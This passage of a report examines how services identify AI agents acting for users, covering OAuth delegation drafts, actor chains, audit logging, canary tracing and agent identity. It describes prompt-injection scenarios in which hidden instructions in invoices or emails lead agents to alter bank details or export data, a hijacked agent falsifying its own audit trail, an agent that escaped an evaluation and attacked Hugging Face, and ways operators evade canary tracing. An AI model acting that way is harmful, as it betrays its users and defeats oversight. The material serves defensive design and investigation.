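South and colleagues use a medical example to show why a token should describe the agent. A doctor's AI assistant that can process only text logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's credentials. The portal treats the assistant as able to use the whole record, including a video assessment, but the assistant bases its diagnosis on the text alone. If the assistant had presented a token stating this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

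Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025) proposed in *OAuth 2.0 Extension* that the request sending Ana to the approval page should name the agent that wants access, in a field called "requested_actor". The agent would then have to authenticate itself before receiving the access token. Ana would thus approve a specific agent, whereas ordinary OAuth identifies only the application. The draft expired without the IETF adopting it.

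Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, try to use only existing standards. Their framework, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software that needs an identifier and short-lived credentials. The user goes in "sub" as before, but the agent goes in "client_id", the claim that OAuth tokens already use for the application. Services could therefore adopt the framework without adding support for "act".

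McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, objects that "client_id" identifies a registration, not necessarily the running agent. A company may register its assistant once and run thousands of agents under that registration. AIMS requires a unique identifier for every agent, so a company that followed it strictly would avoid the problem. McGuinness proposes keeping "client_id" for the registration, "sub" for the user and "act" for the agent, and adding a label that says whether each party is a person, an AI agent or something else.

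### Crossing between companies

An agent that works for an employee may need tokens from dozens of companies, each with its own authorization server. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) relies on the identity provider that already handles the employee's logins. Suppose Ana's assistant at work needs a token from an accounting company. The assistant sends proof of her login to her employer's identity provider, which returns a signed statement addressed to the accounting company's authorization server. That server checks the statement, applies its own rules and issues an access token.

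Here the identity provider brokers the connection between the two applications, so the employer can approve or forbid it centrally. In an ordinary OAuth connection, the identity provider has no visibility into the connection. The accounting company does not ask Ana for approval, which spares her a series of consent screens but leaves a poor record of what she personally agreed to. The arrangement suits workplaces best because both companies must trust the same identity provider.

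The proposal is a specific use of identity chaining, a general method for carrying a user's identity between authorization servers. In June 2026, identity chaining had received final approval and was awaiting publication, according to the IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026).

### Inside the service and on hosting platforms

Once a request reaches the accounting company, it may pass through many internal programs. If each program passes the access token to the next, anyone who finds the token in a log file can use it for a different request. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes replacing the access token with a short-lived token for one transaction when the request enters the company's systems. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the new token can fix details such as the amount of a payment and record the caller's IP address. A thief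 could not reuse it to pay a larger sum, and an internal anomaly check could still use the IP address to identify where the request came from.

The IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) adds an "actor" field for the agent and a "principal" field for whoever started the task. Raut (2026) has continued that work in an individual draft of the same title.

The draft *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) addresses platforms that host many agents for each customer. The person who creates an agent on such a platform is usually not the person allowed to issue credentials for the services it needs. So nobody issues a separate credential for each agent, and all of a customer's agents share one. Carleton works at Anthropic but states that the draft does not represent the company's position.

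Carleton would have the customer's administrator register the platform once at the service's authorization server. After that, the platform signs a short statement for each agent, which lets the authorization server accept agents it has never seen before. An agent keeps its identifier when someone renames it, and the platform never gives that identifier to another agent. A baseline needs both properties, because an agent's history should not restart after a renaming or pass to another agent. However, whoever controls the platform's signing key can sign statements for any of that customer's agents.

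The draft covers agents that act for themselves, so Ana does not appear in its tokens. It leaves agents that act for a user to future documents. Many of its sections, including the one on security, are still placeholders.

The same two facts therefore end up in different places:

| Proposal | The user | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | "sub" | "act" |
| South and colleagues | ID token | separate agent token |
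| Kasselman and colleagues | "sub" | "client_id" |
| Parecki and colleagues | "sub" | "client_id", as the application |
| IETF, transaction tokens for agents | "principal" | "actor" |
| Carleton | absent | "sub" |

A detector that looks for the agent only in "act" would find it in one of these six formats. A detector that assumes "sub" is always a person would mistake Carleton's agents for people, an error that McGuinness's label for the type of party would prevent.

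### When agents hand work to other agents

Suppose Ana asks a general assistant to prepare her tax return. The assistant passes the accounts to a bookkeeping agent, which passes a stack of invoices to a document reader. Each agent exchanges the token it received for a new one before it calls the next party, and the authorization server adds that agent to the record. The accounting service finally receives this from the document reader:

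```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "invoices.read invoices.write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "document-reader",
    "act": {
      "sub": "bookkeeper",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" identifies the agent making the request, and the innermost identifies the first agent in the chain. Under RFC 8693, a service may base its decision only on the outermost actor and the token's main claims; the earlier actors are listed for information. If the accounting company learns that someone has hijacked the bookkeeping agent, the standard does not allow it to refuse this request on the grounds that the bookkeeper appears in the middle of the chain.

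That caution makes sense because the nested entries are weak evidence. The authorization server writes them without signatures from the assistant or the bookkeeper, so a faulty or hijacked server could insert an agent that never took part. If an agent that did take part later denied it, the token would not prove its involvement.

The entries also omit the limits that applied at each step. Two different histories can produce the token above:

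| Step | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Ana to the assistant | read and write | read and write |
| Assistant to the bookkeeper | read and write | read only |
| Bookkeeper to the document reader | read and write | read and write |

In the second history, the document reader received a permission that the bookkeeper never had. The authorization server should have refused to grant it, but RFC 8693 leaves such decisions to the server's policy. The accounting service cannot detect the error from the token.

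### How the 2026 drafts would strengthen the chain

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap most directly. It adds a list with one signed record for each handover between agents. Each record states who delegated to whom, when and with what permissions, and can include precise rules that a program can enforce. The paper's example rule lets an agent check the inventory of one item and nothing else. Each record may grant only permissions that the previous one granted. In the second history, the accounting service would receive a record granting "read" followed by one granting "read and write", and could reject the token.

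The authorization server signs every record. The agent that hands over the work can also sign it, so that neither party can invent or deny the handover alone. Without this optional signature, the record is only as reliable as the server. The server can also pause a handover to ask Ana, for example when the next agent is new to her or the operation is risky. The draft covers only linear chains, so it does not handle two agents that both pass work to the same third agent.

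*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles that treat proof and privacy as separate choices. In the "declared" profiles, the authorization server vouches for the chain. In the "verified" profiles, each agent also signs its own step, and a running cryptographic record ties each step to the earlier ones. Either type can show the service the whole chain, a selected part of it or only the current agent.

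The accounting company may not need to know that Ana uses a tax assistant. A verified profile that shows only the current agent would hide this from the company, while an auditor with the retained proofs could still check the earlier steps. But a service can refuse every request that passed through the hijacked bookkeeper only if the bookkeeper's involvement is disclosed to it. The draft by Prasad and colleagues does not cover the rules about what each agent may do, so its signatures are better evidence of who took part than of what limits applied.

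McGuinness's actor profile standardizes the format of the "act" claim and how servers should extend it, but leaves proof to two optional companion documents. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) has each agent sign its own participation and the target it authorized. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) describes an experimental way to document where the "act" entries came from.

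*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the authorization server from the handovers. The server issues the first token and ties it to the assistant's key. The assistant then signs a narrower token for the bookkeeper's key, and the service checks the whole sequence. This should be faster when agents hand over many small jobs, but the authorization server can no longer refuse a handover or prompt Ana about it.

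Long chains are still hard to use in anomaly detection, even when the whole chain is proven. If the bookkeeper chooses a different document reader each week, the pair (Ana, document reader) is new every time. The pair (Ana, assistant) would change less often, but it depends on the innermost entry, which RFC 8693 bars from access decisions. A service could still use that pair to alert an analyst.

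A signature also doesn't show that an agent had good reason to hand work over. If the bookkeeper follows a hidden instruction in an invoice and sends the accounts to a stranger's agent, the bookkeeper's signature on that handover will still be genuine.

### What a scope cannot express

In all these tokens, the scope defines what the agent may do. When Ana asked for her supplier records to be updated, she meant addresses and phone numbers. The scope "suppliers.write" also covers every supplier's bank details, because of how the accounting company divided its permissions. Each service defines its own scopes, so neither Ana nor the agent's developer can request a narrower one than the service offers.

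Scopes become coarser still when one token covers several services because, as Jones and colleagues note, the token grants every requested scope at every service. If the agent needs to read Ana's email and edit her accounts, a single token with the scopes "read" and "edit" for both services gives it four permissions, including permission to edit her email. A separate token for each service would give it only the two permissions it needs.

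South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "prepare my tax return," from limits on resources, such as "may read this folder." People think in tasks, but conventional software can reliably enforce only resource limits. They therefore propose having a language model translate the user's instruction into resource rules and show them to the user for approval. For example, if a user wrote that an agent may use the folders for one project but not the financial ones, the model would list the permitted and forbidden folders.

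Such rules would hold even if someone later tricked the agent, because ordinary software enforces them. The translation is the weak point. The researchers leave its reliability to future work, and a user who skims the list may approve a mistake. Kasselman and colleagues likewise expect a planning step to turn a task into permissions, but their framework does not cover the method.

OAuth can already express permissions in more detail than single words. Parecki and colleagues allow their grant to include structured authorization details, which could name one supplier and the fields that the agent may change. These details are useful only if the service defines and enforces them. For open-ended tasks, nobody may know at the start which permissions the agent will need. For example, an agent told to deal with Ana's overdue bills might have to pay one, dispute another and ask for more time on a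 third.

### Agents misled within their permissions

An agent can do serious harm without exceeding its scope. In the earlier example, a hidden instruction in an invoice causes Ana's agent to change a supplier's bank details. The agent's delegation token is genuine, names Ana and the agent correctly, and includes the "suppliers.write" scope. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses one party's authority to serve another.

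Delegation tokens can limit the effects of the deception but cannot detect it. Under AIMS, the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so an injected instruction cannot make it reveal them. This does not protect the supplier, because the software around the model still attaches the token to whatever request the model makes.

Dividing a task between agents can help more. If the agent that reads documents has a read-only token, an instruction in an invoice cannot make it edit anything. But that agent may repeat the instruction in its summary, and another agent with permission to edit may then obey it.

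For sensitive actions, a service can require approval of the particular operation. Under an individual draft on transaction challenges, published through the IETF, the service responds to the agent's request with a challenge. The agent takes the challenge to an authorization server, which obtains any approval needed and issues a transaction token for that operation. This would let Ana see the new account number before the change took effect.

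Kasselman and colleagues add that a click inside the agent's window should not count as approval, because a hijacked agent could misreport the click or show Ana something other than the real request. Their framework requires the authorization server to record her decision, for example after sending a notification to her phone. They concede that the existing protocol for such notifications fits poorly when an agent needs approval halfway through a task. A service must also know which operations need her approval, and if it asks about too many, Ana will stop reading the requests.

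### Services that do not offer delegation

Ana can't give her agent a delegation token for a service that doesn't issue or accept one. If the accounting company offers only a website and a password, the agent must use her session, and the company sees one user with two sets of habits. Most of the browsing agents described earlier work this way. Delegation therefore helps most with APIs and purpose-built tools, and least with the ordinary websites where agents are hardest to tell apart from their users.

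Even purpose-built tools rarely used OAuth in the best-known count. Astrix Security, which sells protection for non-human accounts, examined more than 5,200 open-source Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers in 2025. It found that 88% needed credentials but only 8.5% used OAuth, while 53% relied on long-lived secrets such as API keys. Because Astrix counted published code, an abandoned hobby project weighs as much as a server with a million users. Many MCP servers also run on the user's own computer, where the protocol does not call for OAuth. Servers that companies host for customers may use OAuth considerably more often.

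Using OAuth also doesn't guarantee that the agent is named. A server can accept an ordinary OAuth token that identifies Ana and an application but not which agent is running. Since few organizations treat agents as having their own identity, many probably could not fill in "act" correctly if a service required it.

The number of competing drafts gives developers a reason to wait. At a June 2026 meeting on OAuth and AI agents, one participant had collected more than 70 links on agents and delegation and said there was too much for one person to read, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it carries no endorsement. When a working group adopts a draft, it agrees to work on it without necessarily agreeing with its contents. Each version expires within six months, though its authors can replace it with a new one.

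| Proposal | Version | Standing | Version expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, token exchange | RFC 8693, 2020 | published standard | never |
| Tulshibagwale and colleagues, transaction tokens | 11, July 2026 | agreed in the OAuth group, which planned to submit it for final approval in December 2026 | January 2027 |
| Parecki and colleagues, identity assertion grant | 04, May 2026 | OAuth group draft | 22 November 2026 |
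| Kasselman and colleagues, AIMS | 03, July 2026 | now a draft of the IETF's WIMSE group, under the name draft-ietf-wimse-aims | replaced by September 2026 |
| Raut, transaction tokens for agents | 02, May 2026 | individual draft | 23 November 2026 |
| Carleton, workload authorization grant | 00, August 2026 | individual draft | 4 February 2027 |
| McGuinness, actor profile | 00, April 2026 | individual draft | 1 November 2026 |
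| McGuinness, actor receipts | April 2026 | individual draft | 29 October 2026 |
| McGuinness, hop proofs | 00, July 2026 | individual draft | 5 January 2027 |
| Prasad and colleagues, actor chains | 01, June 2026 | individual draft | 17 December 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues, delegation chain | 00, June 2026 | individual draft | 8 December 2026 |
| Li and colleagues, delegated authorization | 03, July 2026 | individual draft | 25 January 2027 |
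| Thilina and Dissanayaka, on behalf of a user | 02, August 2025 | individual draft | expired by February 2026 |

The proposals closest to completion are for passing identity between companies or protecting requests within one company. The proposals for proving a chain of agents, or recording the limits at each step, are all still individual drafts. A service can already distinguish Ana from her agent using RFC 8693, which has supported a token with one user and one agent since 2020.

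The US government has so far concentrated on getting organizations to use existing standards. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper proposing a project to demonstrate how organizations could apply identity and authorization standards such as OAuth to software and AI agents. The center requested comments by April 2 on how to identify agents, delegate authority to them, trace their actions and limit the damage from prompt injection. The paper does not require Ana's accounting company to accept a delegation token. Later in February, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes research on agent security and identity.

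## Finding out afterwards who did it: attribution in audit logs

A delegation token can show a service who is acting for whom when a request arrives, but a company may discover a theft weeks later. Its investigators then have to rely on what the participants wrote down at the time. Attribution means establishing which person or agent performed an action, and on whose authority. When agents and people share accounts, it involves four questions:

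1. Which account made the request?
2. Which software sent it?
3. Who authorized that software to act?
4. What had that person asked it to do?

Ordinary audit logs usually show only which account took an action, not which agent acted, who set it up or who should be held responsible. In a dispute, responsibility may matter most. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of an agent that books a trip and exceeds the budget its user set. Everyone may agree on which account paid, which agent made the booking and who set it up, and still disagree about who should bear the cost. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents.

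### One export at 2 a.m.

Ana's employer notices an unusual line in the log of its customer database:

```
2026-11-12 02:04:31 user=ana action=export object=customer-list rows=48210 result=ok
```

At least four explanations fit it:

- Ana was awake and exported the list herself.
- Her agent exported it while working on a report she had asked for.
- The agent was working on that report when it read an email with a hidden instruction to export the list and send it to a stranger.
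- A thief who had copied Ana's session cookie exported the list.

In each case the database received the same command with the same valid cookie, so it wrote the same log line. But depending on the case, the company may need to do nothing, reduce the agent's permissions, find the malicious email, or end the session and check Ana's computer for malware. If it guesses wrong, it may discipline Ana while the thief still has access.

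Further entries narrow the possibilities. Each row of the table adds one entry to those above it. The table applies when the entries are genuine and nobody has stolen the agent's key or tricked Ana into approving anything.

| Entry added | Ana, by hand | Agent, on its task | Hijacked agent | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's account name | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Her home network address | possible | possible | possible | unlikely |
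| A signature made with an agent's own key | ruled out | possible | possible | unlikely |
| Ana's approval of that agent's access, given on her phone | ruled out | possible | possible | ruled out |
| Her instruction: "Count our customers by region" | ruled out | possible | possible | ruled out |
| An email ordering the export, which the agent read at 2:03 | ruled out | unlikely | likely | ruled out |

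The signature shows that Ana didn't do it herself, but a thief with her cookie might have connected a different agent to her account. Her approval on the phone rules out that possibility.

A missing signature is harder to interpret. If the agent can also use Ana's cookie, an unsigned request may still have come from the agent.

Ana's instruction makes it unlikely that she told the agent to take the list, a fifth possible explanation, but it doesn't show whether the agent misjudged the task or obeyed someone else. The email suggests that the agent obeyed someone else, although an agent can ignore a malicious instruction it has read and still export a list because it misjudged the task.

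Neither Ana's conversation with her agent nor the email passes through the customer database, so the database's log cannot contain the last two entries, however detailed the company makes it.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 primary sources for *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action by an agent to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They conclude that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three end to end. The review covers only public evidence, so it may miss good systems that companies keep private.

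### Non-repudiation and shared credentials

Non-repudiation means having enough evidence that someone performed an action to convince a third party, such as a court, even if that person denies it. Engineers usually rely on digital signatures, which only someone with the secret key can produce but anyone can check. This evidence is weaker if more than one party could have used the key.

A session cookie is poor evidence of who acted, even without an agent, because the service that issued the cookie has it too. When Ana shares the cookie with an agent, the log shows only that Ana, her agent or someone else with the cookie exported the list.

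This can hurt either the employee or the employer. If company policy holds employees responsible for everything done under their accounts, Ana may take the blame for an export that she neither ordered nor knew about. But if Ana is about to join a competitor, she can export the list by hand and blame her agent, and her employer could not disprove this from the log line. An honest denial is also less convincing, because a guilty employee would say the same thing.

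Giving the agent its own key helps only if Ana cannot use that key. If the agent runs on her laptop and keeps its key in a file she can read, she can sign the export with it and blame the agent. Running the agent on a vendor's servers makes the key harder for her to get, but the vendor then has to be trustworthy.

A hijacked agent's signature on the export would be genuine, but it wouldn't be evidence that Ana wanted the list exported. Signed handovers between agents have the same limitation.

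### Separate records from the user, the agent and the service

No single participant sees the whole incident, so investigators need records from several. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to collect and link these records. The September draft, an individual submission to the IETF, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To get a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

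Under the proposal, each participant records its own part. The user's software records what the user asked for and approved, the agent records its decisions and handovers, and the service records what it carried out. The draft defines four types of record:

| Type | Contents | Example from Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | her request for a count by region |
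| Action | one call to a tool or service, recorded where it took effect | the export at 2:04 |
| Delegation | who gave authority to whom, and with what limits | her agent lets a second agent read customer records until 3:00 |
| Authorization transition | a change in permissions, with its cause | at 16:25 Ana approves exports as well as reading |

The last type matters because an agent's permissions can change during a task. An investigator who has all the changes in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at 2:04.

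An action record for the export, adapted from the draft's sample, might look like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "act-456",
  "trace_id": "trace-abc",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-12T02:04:31Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "report-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "ana" },
  "action": {
    "target": "customer-database",
    "operation": "export"
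  },
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["customers.read", "customers.export"]
  }
}
```

Every record from the same task carries the same "trace_id". The "parent_id" identifies the earlier event that led to the current one. An investigator collects all the records marked "trace-abc" from the participants and follows the parent IDs back. Here "int-001" is Ana's request for a count, so the investigator can see that the export followed from a request that did not mention exporting.

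The identifiers are part of a shared audit context, which is sent with each request in an HTTP header or inside the access token. The method depends on every participant passing the same identifiers along, because no central program works out which records belong together. A participant that drops the identifiers breaks the audit trail.

A hijacked agent can also mislead the investigator while leaving the chain of log entries intact. After obeying the email, it can still record Ana's request as the parent of the export. The database can confirm that the export happened and when, but it cannot check the reason. To find the real cause, the investigator would need a record of what the agent had read.

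### Why the agent's own record is not enough

An agent's own log is useful, but Kühlewind and Birkholz write in their draft that it "cannot, by itself, deliver non-repudiation to a third party". The agent's behaviour is under investigation, and whoever runs the agent may be able to edit the log. The draft therefore treats the agent as untrusted and has a separate auditing service sign and store the records.

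Services also log each request as they received it, regardless of what the agent reports. If the agent's log shows a count of customers but the database's log shows an export of 48,210 rows, investigators can use the discrepancy as evidence.

In a simpler variant, each agent runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the agents it deals with. This avoids a separate channel to an outside store, but investigators have to place more trust in the companies running the agents. The two approaches can work together.

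The draft adds two optional forms of proof. One is attestation, which is evidence of which software was running, and in what configuration, when an action took place. The machine produces the evidence, and a separate verifier compares it with reference values. This could expose an agent whose code an attacker had changed, but probably not the agent that obeyed the email, because a hidden instruction can redirect an agent without changing its software.

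The other form is a transparency log, a list that its operator can add to but that nobody can otherwise change without being detected. When a company registers a signed record, the log returns a receipt proving that the record existed with that content at that time. Ana's employer could not later invent an instruction from her to blame her and claim to have registered it on November 11. But the receipt does not prove that the record was true when the company registered it.

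Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design does not help if a service refuses to record what happened, if all the participants collude, or if the model behind the agent is misaligned. They designed it for finding out afterwards what happened and leave blocking actions in real time out of scope, so it would not have stopped the export. The field names in the sample records are placeholders, and the draft leaves the detailed formats to future work.

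Cookies are another difficulty because the draft bases authority and delegation on OAuth, which many browsing agents bypass. In a May comment on the proposal, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on delegation chains in which one step uses a cookie, an API key or a custom session token.

### The proposal at the IETF

In May 2026 the draft's authors and Pam Dingle of Microsoft asked the IETF for a "birds of a feather" session, a first discussion of a possible topic, aiming to form a working group. Their request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), argued that existing logs, tracing systems and authorization frameworks each capture part of what happens but offer no common way to connect the parts across companies.

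The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on July 6, and the request's public history gives no reason. Lack of interest in agents is unlikely to be the reason, because the July meeting in Vienna included five such sessions, three of them on communication and coordination between AI agents (IETF, 2026).

The auditing proposal got its session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of proposed solutions. It included short talks on uses for end users, for companies setting up cloud systems, and for audio and text, then half an hour of open discussion about the scope and charter of a possible group. The IETF was therefore still considering what an auditing group should do and was far from agreeing on a log format.

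### Tracing an agent that carries no label

Audit records work best when the operator, the person or company running the agent, cooperates. A thief's agent will not send an audit context. Outsiders may be unable to find even an honest operator.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack and began reconstructing what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations, from which the agent had escaped. The attack traffic offered no standard way to connect the attack to that evaluation. Hugging Face learned whose agent it was only when the two investigations came together.

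The researchers propose a tracing method for agents that use a model hosted by an AI company, here called the vendor. The victim sees what the agent does but not which account pays for its model. The vendor sees the model calls and the account, but not what the agent does elsewhere. The method gives both sides something to match:

1. An authorized investigator, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal, called a canary, where the agent will read it.
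2. The agent passes the text to its model, so the signal enters the vendor's logs.
3. The investigator notes when the agent read the text and asks each vendor to search a short period around that time.
4. The vendor finds the sessions that contain the signal and identifies the accounts behind them.

The simplest canary is an unusual string, such as the made-up reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. When nobody tried to evade the method, the vendor's search found every code the researchers put into conversations and every random identifier they planted in replies from test servers.

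Web pages were harder because agents often process a page before passing it to the model. When the researchers had a language model extract the content first, the most durable codes still survived more than 60% of the time. Codes in visible text and file names generally survived more often than codes in hidden fields.

An exported file might also serve as a canary, since the paper allows any piece of the agent's input that is long enough and unique within the search period. If an agent passed Ana's customer list to its model at 2:04, a vendor could search for one distinctive row. The search would fail if the agent saved the file without reading it.

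### Canaries that survive rewriting

A malicious operator can remove such strings by having another program paraphrase everything the agent reads, so the researchers also tested canaries based on meaning or style, such as a caller's emotional state or the purpose and layout of a web page. One such property is not enough to identify anyone, because many sessions contain, for example, an angry caller. The investigator therefore secretly chooses k properties from a list of n, and the vendor reports a match if it finds at least m of the k.

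The list in the conversation test had n = 30 properties, which gives 142,506 possible combinations of k = 5. If m = 3, an operator has to remove at least k − m + 1 = 3 of the five secret properties to escape. An operator who removes a random half of the list will escape half the time, assuming the vendor detects every property that remains. To be certain of escape, the operator has to remove n − m + 1 = 28 of the 30.

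The table shows how often the vendor matched marked sessions when k was 5. The last column gives the share of unmarked sessions that the vendor matched by mistake.

| Test | m | No evasion | Everything paraphrased | Known properties rewritten | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

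Paraphrasing had little effect except in conversations, where an operator who knew the list and rewrote each property it found could escape most matches. The web results changed little because pages repeat their purpose in headings, menus and body text.

Choosing more properties made conversations harder to disguise. With nine properties, the vendor still matched 84.7% of conversations after the same kind of rewriting. The rewriting removed 28% of the names and other named entities and 27% of the numbers, details a scam agent may need. In similar tests on the hacking exercises, rewriting cut the share of exercises the agent solved from 39% to 17% with six properties and from 31% to 9% with seven. The researchers caution that these tests used different settings from those in the table, so they do not measure how much each escape in the table would reduce the agent's performance.

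An operator could instead drop every session that contains too many properties from the list, but ordinary sessions contain these properties too. At strict settings, this strategy would have discarded 84.0% of unmarked conversations and 45.9% of unmarked web pages.

### False matches and other limits of canaries

The vendor's search has the same problem with rare events as anomaly detection. If 10,000 conversations were active in the search period and one belonged to the suspect, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong candidates. A stricter setting that required six of nine properties had a rate of 0.20%, which would produce about 20 wrong candidates, and the vendor would have found the right conversation 79.0% of the time. The researchers present the result as a ranked list for people to review, and it would be poor grounds for suspending anyone automatically.

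The laboratory data leave further uncertainty. A model wrote all the conversations. The marked web and hacking examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more material, and the researchers did not compare examples of equal length. The false-match rate for the hacking exercises is based on only 150 sessions.

Operators can avoid the method by running a model on their own machines. The investigator must also get the signal to the agent while the agent is still active, and know roughly when the agent read it. That is easy when the agent answers messages, but harder when the investigator has to guess which page it will visit next. Other agents may read the same page in the same few minutes, and the vendor would match those agents too.

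Even a correct match identifies only an account with the vendor. If a thief opened that account with a stolen card, or took over someone else's, investigators still have to find out who was using it. The vendor's logs may contain the operator's instructions to the agent, which a service's own log seldom does, so a match can help with the fourth question as well as the second.

### The privacy cost of detailed records

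Answering all four questions requires a log with far more information about Ana than answering only the first. Flanagan compares a record of visits to several airline websites with an instruction to an agent to find a flight. The instruction might include a medical condition, a maximum price and a job interview that the traveller wants to hide from an employer. An employer that runs the agent and keeps its prompts has that information.

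Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that audit records will often contain personal and confidential information. They suggest registering only a hash of a conversation in the transparency log. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. The company keeps the conversation itself under its own access rules, and an auditor can later use the hash to check that nobody has altered the conversation.

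A hash protects a long conversation better than a short one because a long one is harder to guess. Someone who suspects that Ana typed "Export the customer list" can hash that sentence and compare the result with the registered hash. The company can prevent this by adding secret random data before hashing. Even then, as Kühlewind and Birkholz note, the registration reveals that an interaction took place and when.

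The identifiers that link the records also link Ana's activities. If her agent uses one trace identifier with a pharmacy, a bank and an airline, the three can tell that the requests belong to the same task. The audit context can also reveal which agents took part and how large the task was. Companies already trace requests this way inside their own systems, and Kühlewind and Birkholz say that people routinely use such data to profile accounts and plan attacks.

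Using a different identifier for each service would make this harder. The company where the task began could keep the list showing which identifiers belong together and disclose it only to an auditor. But the auditor would then depend on that company to reconstruct the incident, and the company may itself be under suspicion. Encrypting the shared identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it avoids some of this dependence, if the participants agree on the auditor in advance.

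The services may not need Ana's name. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority for a particular action without knowing who granted it. For example, a pharmacy could accept a valid permission to collect one prescription, while a separate record linking the permission to Ana stays closed unless someone disputes the collection.

How long to keep the records is a separate choice. Ana's employer can limit what a curious manager or an intruder can read by deleting prompts after 30 days. But if the employer discovers the export after 60 days, nobody can recover her instruction from the hash that may remain in the transparency log.

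Canary tracing requires vendors to keep searchable records of what their customers' agents read, at least for a time. Someone with access to the search could misuse it, for example by placing an unusual phrase on a page about a medical condition and learning whose agents had visited. Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept requests only from authorized parties with a legitimate reason, limit and record those requests, and run the search internally so that the investigator never sees unrelated sessions. They also want the vendor's abuse-response or legal process to review a match before anyone acts on it.

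## How an agent can prove its identity to a service

Canary tracing is a slow way to find out whose agent visited a website, and it can lead to the wrong account. If agents proved their identity with every request, a service would know immediately whose agent it was. But "the agent's identity" can refer to several things, and proving one doesn't prove the others.

### What the identity could refer to

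Suppose Ana's bookkeeping assistant, run by LedgerCo, has 300 invoices to read. It starts a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the job on a cheaper model and shuts down after five minutes. Ben, another LedgerCo customer, is using the same assistant at the same time.

| | Ana's assistant | Its sub-agent | Ben's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | large | small | large |
| Product | bookkeeper | bookkeeper | bookkeeper |
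| Company that runs it | LedgerCo | LedgerCo | LedgerCo |
| Running instance | 4071 | 4072 | 5310 |
| Instance and user | 4071 for Ana | 4072 for Ana | 5310 for Ben |

A service that receives only the product or company name cannot distinguish between Ana's assistant, its sub-agent and Ben's assistant. If the service receives only the model name, it groups the two assistants together and separates the sub-agent from them. If it receives only the instance number, it can distinguish all three but cannot tell that two of them work for Ana.

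A service needs only the company's name to report excessive requests to that company. To stop one hijacked agent without cutting off LedgerCo's other customers, it needs an identifier for that agent's instance. A behavioural baseline for Ana's agents has to be tied to the product and the user, because an instance that lasts five minutes never builds up a history.

Otsuka and colleagues add the agent's configuration (its instructions, tools and credentials) as a level between the model and the running instance. They place most identity-related weaknesses at this level, because an attacker can inject instructions or steal credentials without altering the model.

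*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes recording the levels separately. It extends OpenID Connect, a standard that many single sign-on services use, with required fields for the agent's type, model, provider and instance, and for whoever most recently delegated authority to it. The field for the model's version is only recommended, so a service might not notice an update that changes the agent's behaviour.

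Engineers discussed the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it at the IETF's November 2026 meeting, in a joint session of the OAuth and workload identity (WIMSE) groups. Flanagan reports that the discussion concerned OAuth's client identifiers, and that people have often been imprecise about which of the two an identifier refers to. All three agents in the table could share one client identifier, which is the problem McGuinness raises about "client_id". Flanagan also uses a sub-agent as an example, and argues that not every party to a transaction needs to know everything about it.

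### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is the main proposal for the open web, where an agent and a service may have had no earlier contact. It identifies an agent by its company or product. The IETF's *WG Action*, which announced the working group, describes cases where an automated client is meant to show that it belongs to a specific company or developer, or is part of a specific product.

The protocol builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a method for signing parts of a web request that the IETF published as RFC 9421 in 2024. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the steps:

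1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own domain.
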